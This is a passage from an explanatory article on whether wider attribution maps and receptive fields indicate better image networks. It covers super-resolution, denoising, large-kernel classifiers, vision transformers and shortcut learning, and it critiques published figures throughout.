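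*SP-MoMamba* (Zou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses LAM and the DI to support a narrower claim, that distant regions of an image interact in its network. The network groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions and passes information between them. On a picture of birds, its DI is 24.36, compared with 19.28 for MambaIR and 23.91 for MambaIRv2, two earlier networks of the same family. The paper describes both earlier networks as relatively localised, although MambaIRv2 is less than half a point behind. SP-MoMamba's DI is 45.53 and 48.24 on two other images. Its DI thus rises by more than 20 points from the birds to either of these images, whereas the three networks differ by about 5 points at most on the birds.

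Their benchmark results do not follow the DI either. On Urban100, where distant repetitions should matter most, the light version of MambaIRv2 beats the standard SP-MoMamba at all three enlargements: 33.26 against 32.99 dB at 2×, 29.01 against 28.84 dB at 3× and 26.82 against 26.76 dB at 4×. SP-MoMamba is the smaller network, with 559,000 parameters to 790,000 at 4×, and it scores higher on Manga109, a collection of comics. Zou and colleagues do not specify which versions of the networks produced the DI values, so the comparison is only approximate.

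The number of contributing pixels can also change while the network stays the same. *MultiAltitudeSR* (2026) applies a variant of LAM to a network that enlarges drone photographs of farmland, and measures the radius of the circle around the map's centre that contains half the attribution. The radius fell from 15.28 pixels at an altitude of 20 metres to 5.38 pixels at 70 metres, so the circle covered about an eighth as many pixels. But each pixel covers more ground from higher up, and the area of ground that the network used stayed broadly the same.

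*DACESR* (2026), by contrast, concludes that using more pixels does not necessarily lead to better reconstruction. It compares LAM results on images with various kinds of real-world degradation. SwinIR used more pixels but often produced cluttered textures, while a network called DVMSR consistently used the fewest and produced clear textures. This comparison, too, rests on selected examples, and it is stronger evidence against a general rule that using more pixels is better than for a rule that using fewer is better.

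Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HIMOSA*, treat drawing on a wider area of the image as a strength in one comparison and a weakness in another. They present a network for satellite and aerial images whose attention skips redundant positions. In a supplement, they show LAM maps on which HIMOSA has a higher DI than earlier methods, and take this to confirm that their design improves the "interpretability and reliability" of the reconstruction, although the DI measures neither. In the main text, they compare HIMOSA with a rival called ATD-light using causal effect maps, a method that changes parts of the input and records whether the result gets better or worse. ATD-light drew on a wider range of the image, and most of what it drew on made its reconstruction worse.

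## Do the extra pixels help the network or mislead it?

Gu and Dong's LAM maps don't show whether a pixel helps or spoils a reconstruction, because LAM makes no comparison with the original image. Gu and Dong later worked on a method that does, the causal effect map (CEM). *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies CEM to networks for super-resolution, noise removal and rain removal.

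### Replacing one patch at a time

CEM relies on intervention, which means changing part of the input and measuring what happens to the output. The researchers first choose a target region, a small textured area of the output that is hard to reconstruct. They divide an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8. For each patch outside the target region, they paste in a patch from another photograph, run the network again and compute the PSNR of the target region alone. They repeat this with many different replacements and take the average:

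effect(p) = PSNR(F(I)) − (1/T) Σₜ PSNR(F(I with p replaced by xₜ))

Here I is the input, F is the network, p is the patch, xₜ is replacement number t, and T is the number of replacements, which is 500 in the full procedure. Suppose the target region has a PSNR of 24.0 dB with the original patch. If the average with replacements is 23.5 dB, the effect is +0.5 dB, so the patch is helpful. If the average is 24.3 dB, the effect is −0.3 dB, so the patch is harmful, because the network does better on average with random content from other photographs.

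Hu and colleagues replace the patch with patches from natural photographs and give each one the same degradation as the rest of the input, whether that is shrinking, noise or rain, so that only the content changes. Painting the patch black would be simpler, and researchers often do this with classifiers, but a restoration network has learned to repair one kind of damage in natural images, and its output depends closely on exact pixel values. A black square in the middle of a façade is unlike anything in its training data. If the reconstruction got worse, we could not tell whether the network had needed the patch's content or had reacted to the square. Blurring the patch can change too little, because a patch of clear sky looks the same before and after.

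The full procedure takes 512,000 runs of the network for a single map, or about ten hours for a large transformer such as HAT. A faster version first tries three replacements per patch. If none changes the PSNR by at least 0.01 dB, the patch counts as having no effect, and only the remaining patches get 50 replacements each. This needs 4.9% of the runs. Over 280 maps, the two versions had an average similarity of 82.6%, so their differences added up to about 17% of the total effect. The fast version is accurate enough to show the overall shape of a map, but the labels of faint patches remain uncertain.

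### Helpful and harmful patches in super-resolution

Hu and colleagues tested twelve super-resolution networks on the 150 hard images from the LAM study. The table gives their results and adds a column for harmful patches as a share of all patches that had an effect. The last column gives the average effect of the most harmful and the most helpful patch.

| Network | Helpful (%) | Harmful (%) | No effect (%) | Harmful share of patches with an effect (%) | Range of effects (dB) |
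|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Restormer | 38.27 | 27.89 | 33.84 | 42 | −0.21 to 1.22 |
| RCAN | 31.07 | 21.38 | 47.55 | 41 | −0.31 to 1.17 |
| HAT | 27.77 | 24.64 | 47.59 | 47 | −0.21 to 0.97 |
| SAN | 27.51 | 24.44 | 48.05 | 47 | −0.29 to 1.40 |
| DRLN | 23.52 | 27.79 | 48.69 | 54 | −0.21 to 1.16 |
| SwinIR | 22.85 | 18.75 | 58.40 | 45 | −0.28 to 1.04 |
| RNAN | 14.25 | 13.32 | 72.43 | 48 | −0.26 to 1.01 |
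| EDSR | 7.85 | 3.41 | 88.74 | 30 | −0.24 to 0.91 |
| SRResNet | 7.04 | 3.03 | 89.93 | 30 | −0.19 to 0.91 |
| SRDenseNet | 6.59 | 2.45 | 90.96 | 27 | −0.26 to 0.94 |
| CARN | 5.87 | 1.97 | 92.16 | 25 | −0.16 to 0.95 |
| SRCNN | 3.06 | 0.12 | 96.81 | 4 | −0.02 to 0.30 |

The results partly support LAM. Five of these networks also appear in Gu and Dong's list of diffusion indices, and both methods put them in nearly the same order: CARN, EDSR and RNAN, followed by RCAN and SAN close together. One method adds up derivatives and the other swaps patches, so their agreement is good evidence that the networks with wide maps do depend on distant pixels.

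But much of that dependence is harmful. At most 30% of the patches with an effect are harmful in the networks that respond to only a small part of the image, compared with 41% to 54% in the seven networks that respond to more than a quarter of it. DRLN has more harmful patches than helpful ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that a network that draws on more of its input is also more likely to be misled, and that future work should improve how well networks distinguish useful input from misleading input.

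These percentages probably overstate the harm. They count patches regardless of the size of the effect, and the most helpful patch typically raises the PSNR by around 1 dB, while the most harmful one lowers it by 0.2 or 0.3 dB. The threshold is also very low, since 0.01 dB changes the squared error by only about 0.2%. If a network with a wide reach has thousands of weak connections to distant pixels, and each one slightly raises or lowers the PSNR at random, about half of them will count as harmful. That alone would push the network's harmful share towards 50%.

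Counting only the helpful patches does not make spread a measure of model quality either. RCAN has more of them than SwinIR or HAT, and a smaller harmful share, but both outperform it on the standard benchmarks. The rule that more pixels are better is therefore too strong. With access to distant pixels, a network can find a matching texture or copy the wrong one, and the number of pixels it draws on does not show which happened.

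### When one patch spoils the result

On one image, CEM shows a large difference between SAN, RCAN and SwinIR, even though their LAM maps all extend widely and might suggest that all three networks handle it well. Replacing the single most harmful patch with unrelated content improves the result by 4.98 dB for SAN, 3.43 dB for RCAN and only 0.31 dB for SwinIR. For SAN, replacing this one small patch outside the target region removes about two thirds of the squared error.

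Hu and colleagues infer that SAN and RCAN are more easily misled than SwinIR. The image shows how badly a network can go wrong but not how often, and their averages over the whole test set do not support the inference as a general rule. On average, the worst patch lowers the score by 0.29 dB for SAN, 0.31 dB for RCAN and 0.28 dB for SwinIR.

They then picked one pixel in the most harmful patch and adjusted only its colour, over 2,000 steps, to bring the target region closer to the original. RCAN's result improved by 5.13 dB and its wrong texture became right, while SwinIR gained much less. This method requires the original image, so it is not a practical repair. The pixel also ended up pure black for both networks, and Hu and colleagues themselves reject black patches as unnatural input. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one pixel outside the target region can greatly change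 RCAN's output than that the pixel's original colour caused the error.

They blame the global pooling in RCAN's channel attention, which they argue discards too much information by reducing each feature map to a single average. To test this, they replaced the global average with averages over blocks of 16 by 16 positions. In their example, the worst patch then did much less harm.

Local averages may also help by reducing a mismatch between training and use. In *Improving Image Restoration by Revisiting Global Information Aggregation*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers usually train restoration networks on small crops and then run them on whole images. MPRNet, for example, learned to remove motion blur from crops that cover 7% of the full picture, so its global averages have a different distribution in use than they had in training. Chu and colleagues replaced them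 with averages over a local window when running the network, without retraining it, and MPRNet's PSNR rose from 32.66 to 33.31 dB on a standard deblurring test. The best window was 384 pixels wide, larger than the 256-pixel training crops, which they attribute to a balance between the benefit of more information and the harm from the mismatch.

Local pooling would relieve either problem, so the RCAN test cannot separate them. The mismatch may matter less in that test, because the images are only 256 pixels wide, closer to the size of a training crop. Unlike the RCAN example, the deblurring result shows an improvement over a whole test set from narrowing the area that a network averages, with its weights unchanged.

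### Noise, rain and missing detail

CEM treats the network as a black box, so it can compare tasks as well as networks. Four network designs appear in all three of Hu and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives the percentage of helpful patches followed by the percentage of harmful ones.

| Network | Super-resolution | Denoising | Deraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet | 7.04 / 3.03 | 3.65 / 0.28 | 1.35 / 3.80 |
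| RCAN | 31.07 / 21.38 | 4.79 / 0.59 | 3.55 / 9.13 |
| SwinIR | 22.85 / 18.75 | 4.85 / 1.83 | 8.91 / 2.71 |
| X-Restormer | 38.27 / 27.89 | 7.87 / 4.17 | 29.55 / 22.38 |

Denoising networks respond to little outside the target region, whatever their design. X-Restormer draws on two thirds of the patches for super-resolution but only 12% for denoising, the highest figure among the nine denoising networks tested. Hu and colleagues explain that the noise is independent at every pixel, so distant content contains no information about the noise in the target region. They suggest that adding global mechanisms to denoising networks may be futile. The local window of Chu and colleagues fits this view, since it improved the denoising results of Restormer, a transformer, by 0.06 to 0.15 dB.

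Research on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, also suggests that the task matters more than the design. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that these models rely on a limited neighbourhood around each pixel because of correlations between pixels in the training images. The best linear denoiser, a simple formula with no network layers, is similarly local. On specialised image collections, the pattern of pixels that matter is very different.

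The size of the neighbourhood also depends on how strong the noise is, and Hu and colleagues tested only one level, with a standard deviation of 50. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed all additive constants from several denoising networks. For a given image, each output pixel is then exactly a weighted sum of the input pixels:

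f(y)ᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) yⱼ

where y is the noisy image and the weights A(i, j) themselves depend on y. The weights show directly which pixels the network averages. As the noise increased, they extended over a larger area, though they still respected the boundaries between objects. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports a related pattern in diffusion models: the patch size that best reproduces a network's output shrinks as the noise falls. A wider map can therefore mean that the input is noisier, with no change in the network.

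Each of the four designs draws on more patches for deraining than for denoising, but the amount ranges from 5% for SRResNet to 52% for X-Restormer. Rain forms streaks that cover several pixels, so the surrounding pixels can help the network identify it. They can also mislead the network, and RCAN has more than twice as many harmful patches as helpful ones on this task. The differences between designs may partly come from training, because Hu and colleagues trained the deraining versions of SRResNet, RCAN and SwinIR themselves and used published weights for the others.

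PSNR is also a doubtful measure of deraining. *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models* (Hu, You and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, shows that networks trained on many varied backgrounds learn the look of the training rain and fail to remove rain from a different simulator, while networks trained on only eight small background images do remove it. A network that fails this way leaves the picture almost untouched, and the PSNR can still be high because the background is intact. A patch that CEM labels helpful on one kind of rain may therefore help little on another.

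### One network for several tasks

Developers increasingly want one network to repair any kind of damage. Hu and colleagues trained SRResNet, RCAN and SwinIR on an equal mixture of shrunken, noisy and rainy images and compared them with versions trained for a single task. The maps for denoising and deraining stayed much the same. On super-resolution, far fewer patches had any effect, and the effects were smaller. Even RCAN and SwinIR drew almost entirely on the area around the target region. Versions of SRResNet and SwinIR trained on seven tasks gave similar results.

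PSNR also fell, most of all on super-resolution. With the design fixed, the version with the narrower map reconstructs images less accurately, which supports the original reading of spread in this case. Hu and colleagues think that the mixed training favoured removing noise and rain, which needs only local information, over generating detail. But only a third of the training examples involved super-resolution, so the networks may simply have learned that task less well, and the narrow map may be a result of that. Restoring the networks' reach without changing the training mixture would help to show whether the narrower reach caused the drop in accuracy.

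### What a replaced patch can and cannot reveal

Replacing patches one at a time misses joint effects. Suppose a façade contains two clear copies of a window pattern, either of which is enough to reconstruct a third. Replacing one copy changes nothing, because the network can still use the other. CEM then labels both as having no effect, although replacing both would ruin the reconstruction. The method may undercount helpful pixels on repetitive images, where distant pixels should help most.

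The labels also depend on where the replacements come from. Switching from DIV2K to Flickr2K, another photo collection, changed RCAN's helpful share only from 31.07% to 30.85% and its harmful share from 21.38% to 21.14%. Taking the replacements from the input image itself produced completely different maps. Hu and colleagues reject that option because patches from one scene are not representative of natural images. Their argument is reasonable, but "harmful" then only means worse for this target region than an average patch from unrelated photographs. Pasting also creates a seam, which is more likely to hurt the reconstruction than to help it, so some neutral patches could look helpful. Hu and colleagues kept the patches small to limit this disturbance, and found that maps made with other patch sizes had similar overall shapes.

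Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal*, tested whether the top patches in a ranking of this kind mattered more than random ones. Their network removes clouds from satellite photographs using other data, such as near-infrared images, radar or pictures from other dates. They replaced patches of this extra data with patches from another scene and ranked them by how much the output changed, whether for better or worse. Replacing the top-ranked radar patches then lowered PSNR by an average of 2.88 dB over the test, compared with 0.98 dB for random ones.

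They also replaced the entire near-infrared input with an image from the wrong scene. PSNR fell from 25.61 to 24.08 dB, close to the 24.00 dB scored by a version of the network without any near-infrared input. Almost all of the 1.6 dB gain from the additional pixels therefore depended on their showing the right scene.

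## Do more accurate image classifiers draw on more of the image?

In super-resolution, Gu and Dong found that networks with wider attribution maps tended to reconstruct hard images better. Some designers of image classifiers hold a similar belief, but they usually support it by measuring how large an area of the input typically influences one unit deep inside the network, rather than by mapping a single prediction.

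### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

A unit in a convolutional network is one number in one feature map, and it depends on a limited region of the input, called its theoretical receptive field. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, the region is 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer extends it to 5 by 5 and a third to 7 by 7. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of medical image reconstruction, gives the general rule, which works backwards from the output:

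rₗ₋₁ = sₗ × rₗ + (kₗ − sₗ)

Here rₗ is the width of the region after layer l, kₗ is the width of that layer's filter (kernel), and sₗ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The calculation starts with a width of 1 for the unit and applies the rule once per layer.

The theoretical field includes every pixel that could affect the unit, however slightly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the effective receptive field, which leaves out the pixels with negligible influence. They measure influence by a derivative:

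∂y₀₀ / ∂xᵢⱼ

where y₀₀ is the unit at the centre of the output and xᵢⱼ is an input pixel. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the central unit and to 0 at all the others, then run an ordinary backward pass down to the input. In most networks the derivative also depends on the image, so they average over many inputs.

The influence roughly follows a bell curve, because many routes through the layers connect a central pixel to the unit, and very few connect a pixel at the edge. In the simplest case, a one-dimensional network in which each unit adds two neighbouring values from the layer below, the number of routes from a pixel is a binomial coefficient. With ten layers, the central pixel has 252 routes and a pixel at either end has one.

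For wider kernels, Luo and colleagues treat a route as a random walk with one step per layer. The variances of the steps add up. If all the weights in a kernel of width k are equal, each step has variance (k² − 1)/12, so after n layers the bell curve has the standard deviation

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The effective field therefore grows almost in proportion to the kernel size but only with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical width, 1 + n(k − 1), grows linearly with depth. Going from 20 to 80 layers of 3 by 3 filters raises the theoretical width from 41 to 161 pixels but only doubles σ, from 3.7 to 7.3. A single layer with a 13 by 13 kernel has the same σ as the 20-layer stack, although its theoretical width is only 13 pixels.

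The derivation assumes a plain stack of layers without nonlinearities. In experiments on artificial networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. They also showed that strides above 1 enlarge the field and that skip (residual) connections shrink it.

An effective receptive field describes one unit, averaged over many images and without regard to class label, while an attribution map explains one class score for one image, so their widths can be very different. In ResNet, a family of image classifiers, the last feature map has 7 by 7 positions, and the network averages over all 49 before it computes the class scores. Even if each position depended on a small region, the 49 regions together could cover the image, and the attribution map could be wide. Conversely, a network whose units all respond to pixels across the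 image may still base a particular label on one small patch.

### Kernels of 31 by 31

If kernel size matters more than depth, a few large kernels should widen the effective field more efficiently than many small ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* with RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31 by 31, about ten times the usual width. Each large filter processes only one feature map, which limits the added parameters to 10.4% and the added computation to 18.6%, compared with using 3 by 3 kernels throughout.

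To measure the effective field, they took 50 photographs from ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, and enlarged them to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They added up each pixel's contribution to the central position of the last feature map. Their area ratio is the share of the image covered by the smallest central square that holds a given percentage of the total contribution. If every pixel contributed equally, the area ratio would equal that percentage.

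| Network | Area holding 20% of the contribution | Area holding 50% | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet, 13 × 13 kernels | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet, up to 31 × 31 kernels | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

ResNet-152 has 51 more layers than ResNet-101, but the area that holds half the contribution is barely larger. Larger kernels make that area about ten times as large. Unlike the Gini coefficient or entropy, the area depends on where the pixels are, so a few pixels that contribute strongly far from the centre would increase it.

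Ding and colleagues also trained RepLKNet with different kernel sizes and tested each version on ImageNet classification and on ADE20K semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns one of 150 categories to every pixel. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, the overlap between the predicted and true regions is divided by the total area covered by either region, and the results are averaged over categories.

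| Kernel size | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 82.11 | 46.05 |
| 7 × 7 | 82.73 | 48.05 |
| 13 × 13 | 83.02 | 48.35 |
| up to 31 × 31 | 83.07 | 49.17 |

This is fairly good evidence that a wider reach helps a classifier up to a point, because the rest of the design stays the same and the network grows only slightly. Nearly all the gain on ImageNet comes from the step up to 13 by 13. Going from there to 31 by 31 adds only 0.05 points, even though the area holding half the contribution grows from 30% to 43% of the image. On ADE20K, the same step still adds 0.82 points.

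The difference between the tasks is clearer in MobileNet V2, a small network for phones. When Ding and colleagues enlarged its kernels from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.33 points, from 71.76% to 73.09%. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes for segmentation, mIoU rose by 3.99 points, from 72.31% to 76.30%. The gains were 0.91 and 3.80 points without a training technique that runs a 3 by 3 layer alongside each large one and merges the two afterwards.

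Large kernels can also make a model much less accurate. In a version of MobileNet V2 without skip connections, enlarging the kernels from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.67% to 53.98%. With skip connections, the same change raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Ding and colleagues suspect that the network has difficulty capturing local detail without the connections.

### Why segmentation gains more than classification

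A model that labels every pixel has to label many that are ambiguous on their own. A grey patch in a street scene might be road, pavement or wall, and only its surroundings show which. A classifier combines evidence from all positions into one answer for the whole photograph, so a unit with a narrow receptive field does less harm.

Image size probably matters too. In the ResNet-101 test, the square holding half of the contribution is about 183 pixels wide. It would cover two thirds of the area of a standard 224-pixel ImageNet input but less than 2% of a 2,048-by-1,024-pixel Cityscapes photograph. The "narrow" field of an ordinary ResNet is narrow mainly in relation to large images, so widening it has less potential to help a classifier that works on small ones.

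Another explanation, from Ding and colleagues, is that large kernels make a network rely more on shape. Many ImageNet photographs can be classified by texture alone, such as fur or scales, but a network that recognises shapes may transfer better to other tasks. With its largest kernels, RepLKNet based a greater share of its predictions on shape than did Swin, a transformer with a similar layout. With 3 by 3 kernels, it relied on texture about as much as ResNet-152 did.

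Even in segmentation, a wider reach can lower accuracy if it is added in the wrong part of the network. Zhang, Ding and Yue (2024), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels*, used 13 by 13 kernels in the last three of a network's four stages. Enlarging them to 15 by 15 left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (81.6% to 81.7%) but lowered mIoU on ADE20K from 46.5% to 45.9%. Keeping them at 13 by 13 but also using them in the first stage lowered mIoU to 44.9%.

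They blame the segmentation module attached to the network, which combines features from early and late stages and relies on the early ones to describe small local areas. When they restricted the module to features from the last stage, the 15 by 15 kernels scored highest, with 42.7% against 42.4% for 13 by 13. That supports their explanation, although the 0.3-point difference is small.

### Wider fields without higher accuracy

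Kernel experiments vary one part of a single design, but across different designs the link between reach and accuracy largely disappears. Kim, Choi and colleagues (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021) compared nine members of the ResNet family, all trained on ImageNet. For each network, they computed the gradient of the central position in the last feature map, set negative values to zero and averaged over a test set of bird photographs. They then fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the result. The table gives the mean of the curve's horizontal and vertical standard deviations.

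| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Effective field, σ (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 75.1 | 69.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.7 | 73.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 63.5 | 76.13 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.4 | 77.37 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 427 | 69.3 | 77.62 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 59.7 | 78.31 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 427 | 59.5 | 78.47 |
| Wide-ResNet-101 | 971 | 58.4 | 78.85 |
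| ResNeXt-101 | 971 | 77.4 | 79.31 |

Of the nine networks, ResNet-34 has by far the widest effective field and the second-lowest accuracy. The correlation between σ and accuracy is −0.54 across all nine but +0.24 without the two shallowest, so the table does not show that accuracy consistently rises or falls with σ. After further training on Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 reached the same test accuracy, 92.71%, although σ was about 80 pixels for ResNet-34 and 59 for ResNet-101.

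Kim and colleagues explain that the size of the effective field depends on depth and kernel size but doesn't reflect other things that make a network accurate, such as the number of feature maps per layer. Wide-ResNet-50 has twice as many feature maps as ResNet-50 in part of each block and is 2.3 points more accurate, though its field is slightly narrower. They also found that the effective field stopped growing with depth, contrary to the square-root rule. The many skip connections in ResNets may explain this.

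However, the inputs are only 224 pixels wide, so a bell curve with a σ of 58 or more covers most of that width. The study therefore shows that differences among wide fields do not predict accuracy, but not how accurate a classifier with a narrow field would be.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how evenly the pixels inside the field contribute, which is closer to what the Gini coefficient measures. They found a checkerboard pattern in which strong and weak contributions alternate. This happens when a kernel of odd width moves two pixels at a time. Along one row, the windows of a three-pixel kernel cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each enter two windows while pixels 2, 4 and 6 enter only one. Over many layers, the difference builds up until some pixels are what Kim and colleagues call "partially dead".

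A kernel four pixels wide would count every pixel twice. Kim and colleagues therefore padded the odd kernels with a row and column of zeros, continued training so the new weights could change, and compared the networks before and after. The checkerboard disappeared, but average accuracy on Caltech-101 fell. They suggest that the uneven weighting acts like mild regularisation, much like randomly dropping parts of the input during training. The evened-out networks did better on tasks that depend on detecting tiny changes in an image. The experiment is a useful counterexample to the idea that a classifier improves when more pixels contribute, because it changes the evenness directly.

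Much of the apparent benefit of a new design can also come from the rest of the architecture. In *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022) placed five ways of combining information across an image into one common architecture, with matched model sizes and similar training. An older method, halo attention, which compares positions only within local windows and a margin around them, performed best. Its ImageNet accuracy was 80.5% with its original block design and 83.0% with the common one, a gain more than twice what RepLKNet got from its largest kernels. Hu, Shi and colleagues conclude that a larger effective field does not guarantee better performance and that its benefits may level off as models grow.

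One of the five methods, deformable convolution, comes from the network InternImage. Its kernel has nine sampling points, but the network calculates from the image where to place them, and they can lie far apart. Enlarging this kernel from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 changed InternImage's accuracy from 83.5% to 83.6%, and a 7 by 7 kernel lowered it to 82.8%, although the network had grown from 30 to 48 million parameters. These results are weak evidence about the effect of reach, since the 3 by 3 kernel could already draw on distant positions. The larger kernels may also have been harder to train.

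### Changing the field by training

A network's effective field can change even when its design stays the same. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. In *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained ConvNeXt-T, which has 7 by 7 kernels, with different teachers. A teacher with 51 by 51 kernels gave the student a visibly larger and denser effective field than transformer teachers did, and the student's ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.00% to 82.17%.

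Huang and colleagues connect the two results and cite a trend linking larger fields to better performance. From their own figures, the wider field seems to explain at most a minor part of the gain. With a ConvNeXt-T teacher, whose kernels are no larger than the student's, accuracy still rose to 81.77%, about two thirds of the improvement. The rest could come from the wider field or from anything else the large-kernel teacher does better. They also support the trend with the comparison by Hu, Shi and colleagues, who argue in the current version of their paper against using the effective field as a measure of quality.

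### Longer training and sparser maps in 522 models

These studies all measure the field of a single unit. The largest recent study of attribution maps for whole predictions, *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026), suggests the opposite. Chou trained 522 copies of ViT-S/16 on ImageNet. This small vision transformer has 22 million parameters and divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches.

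The study began as an investigation of cropping. During training, developers usually show a classifier random crops of each photograph so that it learns to handle partial views. Chou expected that how much of the image a model sees in training would affect how much of it the finished model uses. He varied how small the crops could be and how often small ones occurred, and trained models for 30, 60, 90, 150 or 300 epochs (passes through the training images). He trained 450 models with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and 72 with a newer one called Scion.

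For each model, Chou computed maps for all 50,000 validation images and measured their entropy, which is lower when the scores are more concentrated. The first kind of map uses the gradient of the correct class's score:

gᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ ∂yᶜ/∂aᵢⱼₖ)

Here yᶜ is the score before conversion to a probability, and aᵢⱼₖ is the value of colour channel k at pixel (i, j). The map keeps only pixels where slight brightening would raise the score. Its entropy is at most log(224²), or 10.82.

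The second map is Grad-CAM at the last layer. The third uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units according to their contributions. Chou also applied this method to the last layer. Both maps have one value per patch, so their maximum entropy is log(14²), or 5.28.

With AdamW, average entropy fell with every increase in training length on all three measures. The whole distribution over the 50,000 images shifted lower, though less for last-layer relevance than for the gradient. The Scion models generally followed the same pattern. The crop distribution had no visible effect, contrary to Chou's expectation. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, also had no visible effect on gradient entropy when Chou tried four strengths of it with Scion.

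Longer training both narrowed the maps and made the models more accurate, so the narrower maps could reflect either longer training or higher accuracy. We can partly separate the two using the accuracies. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy among the crop settings that Chou tried with AdamW.

| Training length (epochs) | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
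| 30 | 64.59 | 70.66 |
| 60 | 72.77 | 75.66 |
| 90 | 75.76 | 77.39 |
| 150 | 77.27 | 78.75 |
| 300 | 77.44 | 79.80 |

At 30 epochs, the choice of crop alone moves accuracy by six points, and the best setting at 150 epochs beats the worst at 300 by 1.3 points. If higher accuracy itself narrowed the maps, the crops that raised accuracy at a fixed training length should also have lowered the entropy. Chou found that entropy depended on the training length and not on the crops, so the narrowing seems to come from longer training rather than from better performance.

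This argument pools all the models, which could hide a link between entropy and accuracy. Short runs did best with large crops and long runs with smaller ones, so the correlation could be positive in one group and negative in the other, and cancel out overall. Chou plots entropy against accuracy but does not give the correlation within each training length, which would show whether this happened.

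Chou always mapped the correct class, even when the model had chosen a different one. If maps for rejected classes are more diffuse, this could raise the average entropy of weaker models, since the 30-epoch models misclassified at least 29% of the images and the best 300-epoch models about 20%. But it can hardly be the main cause, because the crop settings changed the error rate by several points without visibly changing the entropy. Larger scores overall are not the cause either, because multiplying every gradient by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. Chou leaves the reason open.

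The three measures are also less independent than they look. In a transformer, each patch position has exchanged information with the others many times by the last layer. A concentrated Grad-CAM or relevance map therefore shows that the final evidence is at only a few positions, but that evidence may have come from all over the image. Only the gradient entropy refers to actual pixels, and Chou considers the gradient maps the hardest of the three to interpret.

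Luo and colleagues had observed that the effective receptive field of a convolutional network grows during training. This and Chou's seemingly opposite result can both be true of one network. Luo and colleagues followed individual units from their random starting weights, while Chou compared class scores in finished transformers. A network's units may come to draw on larger regions while its answer depends on fewer of those regions.

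## Is a model that needs only a few pixels less reliable?

In Chou's experiment, longer training made the transformers more accurate while their maps became narrower. But accuracy on ImageNet's validation images only measures how well a model handles photographs from the same source as its training data. A model can score well there by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. The risk of shortcuts is the best reason to value spread. If a model relies on one small cue, it will fail wherever that cue is absent. Combining evidence from many places lets a model lose some of it and still be right.

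*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that scored well on test images by detecting rulers. Dermatologists had placed a ruler in the picture when they already suspected cancer.

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. For each class, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 99.97% of them correctly but scored only 15.56% on unaltered test images, compared with 94.01% after normal training. A small vision transformer's test accuracy fell from 88.98% to 17.95%. The networks could have learned to recognise the objects, since the rest of each picture was intact,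 but the single pixel was enough to classify the training images.

### When more pixels reduce the error

Suppose that n pixels all carry the same signal μ and that each adds some noise:

xᵢ = μ + eᵢ

The noise eᵢ has mean zero and variance s, and the noise in any two pixels has correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to s, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs, so

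variance of the average = [ns + n(n − 1)rs] / n² = s(r + (1 − r)/n)

With s = 1 and 100 pixels, the variance is 0.01 if the errors are independent (r = 0). If r = 0.5, the variance is 0.505, slightly higher than the 0.5 from two independent pixels. Adding more pixels cannot bring it below 0.5, because the term rs does not shrink as n grows.

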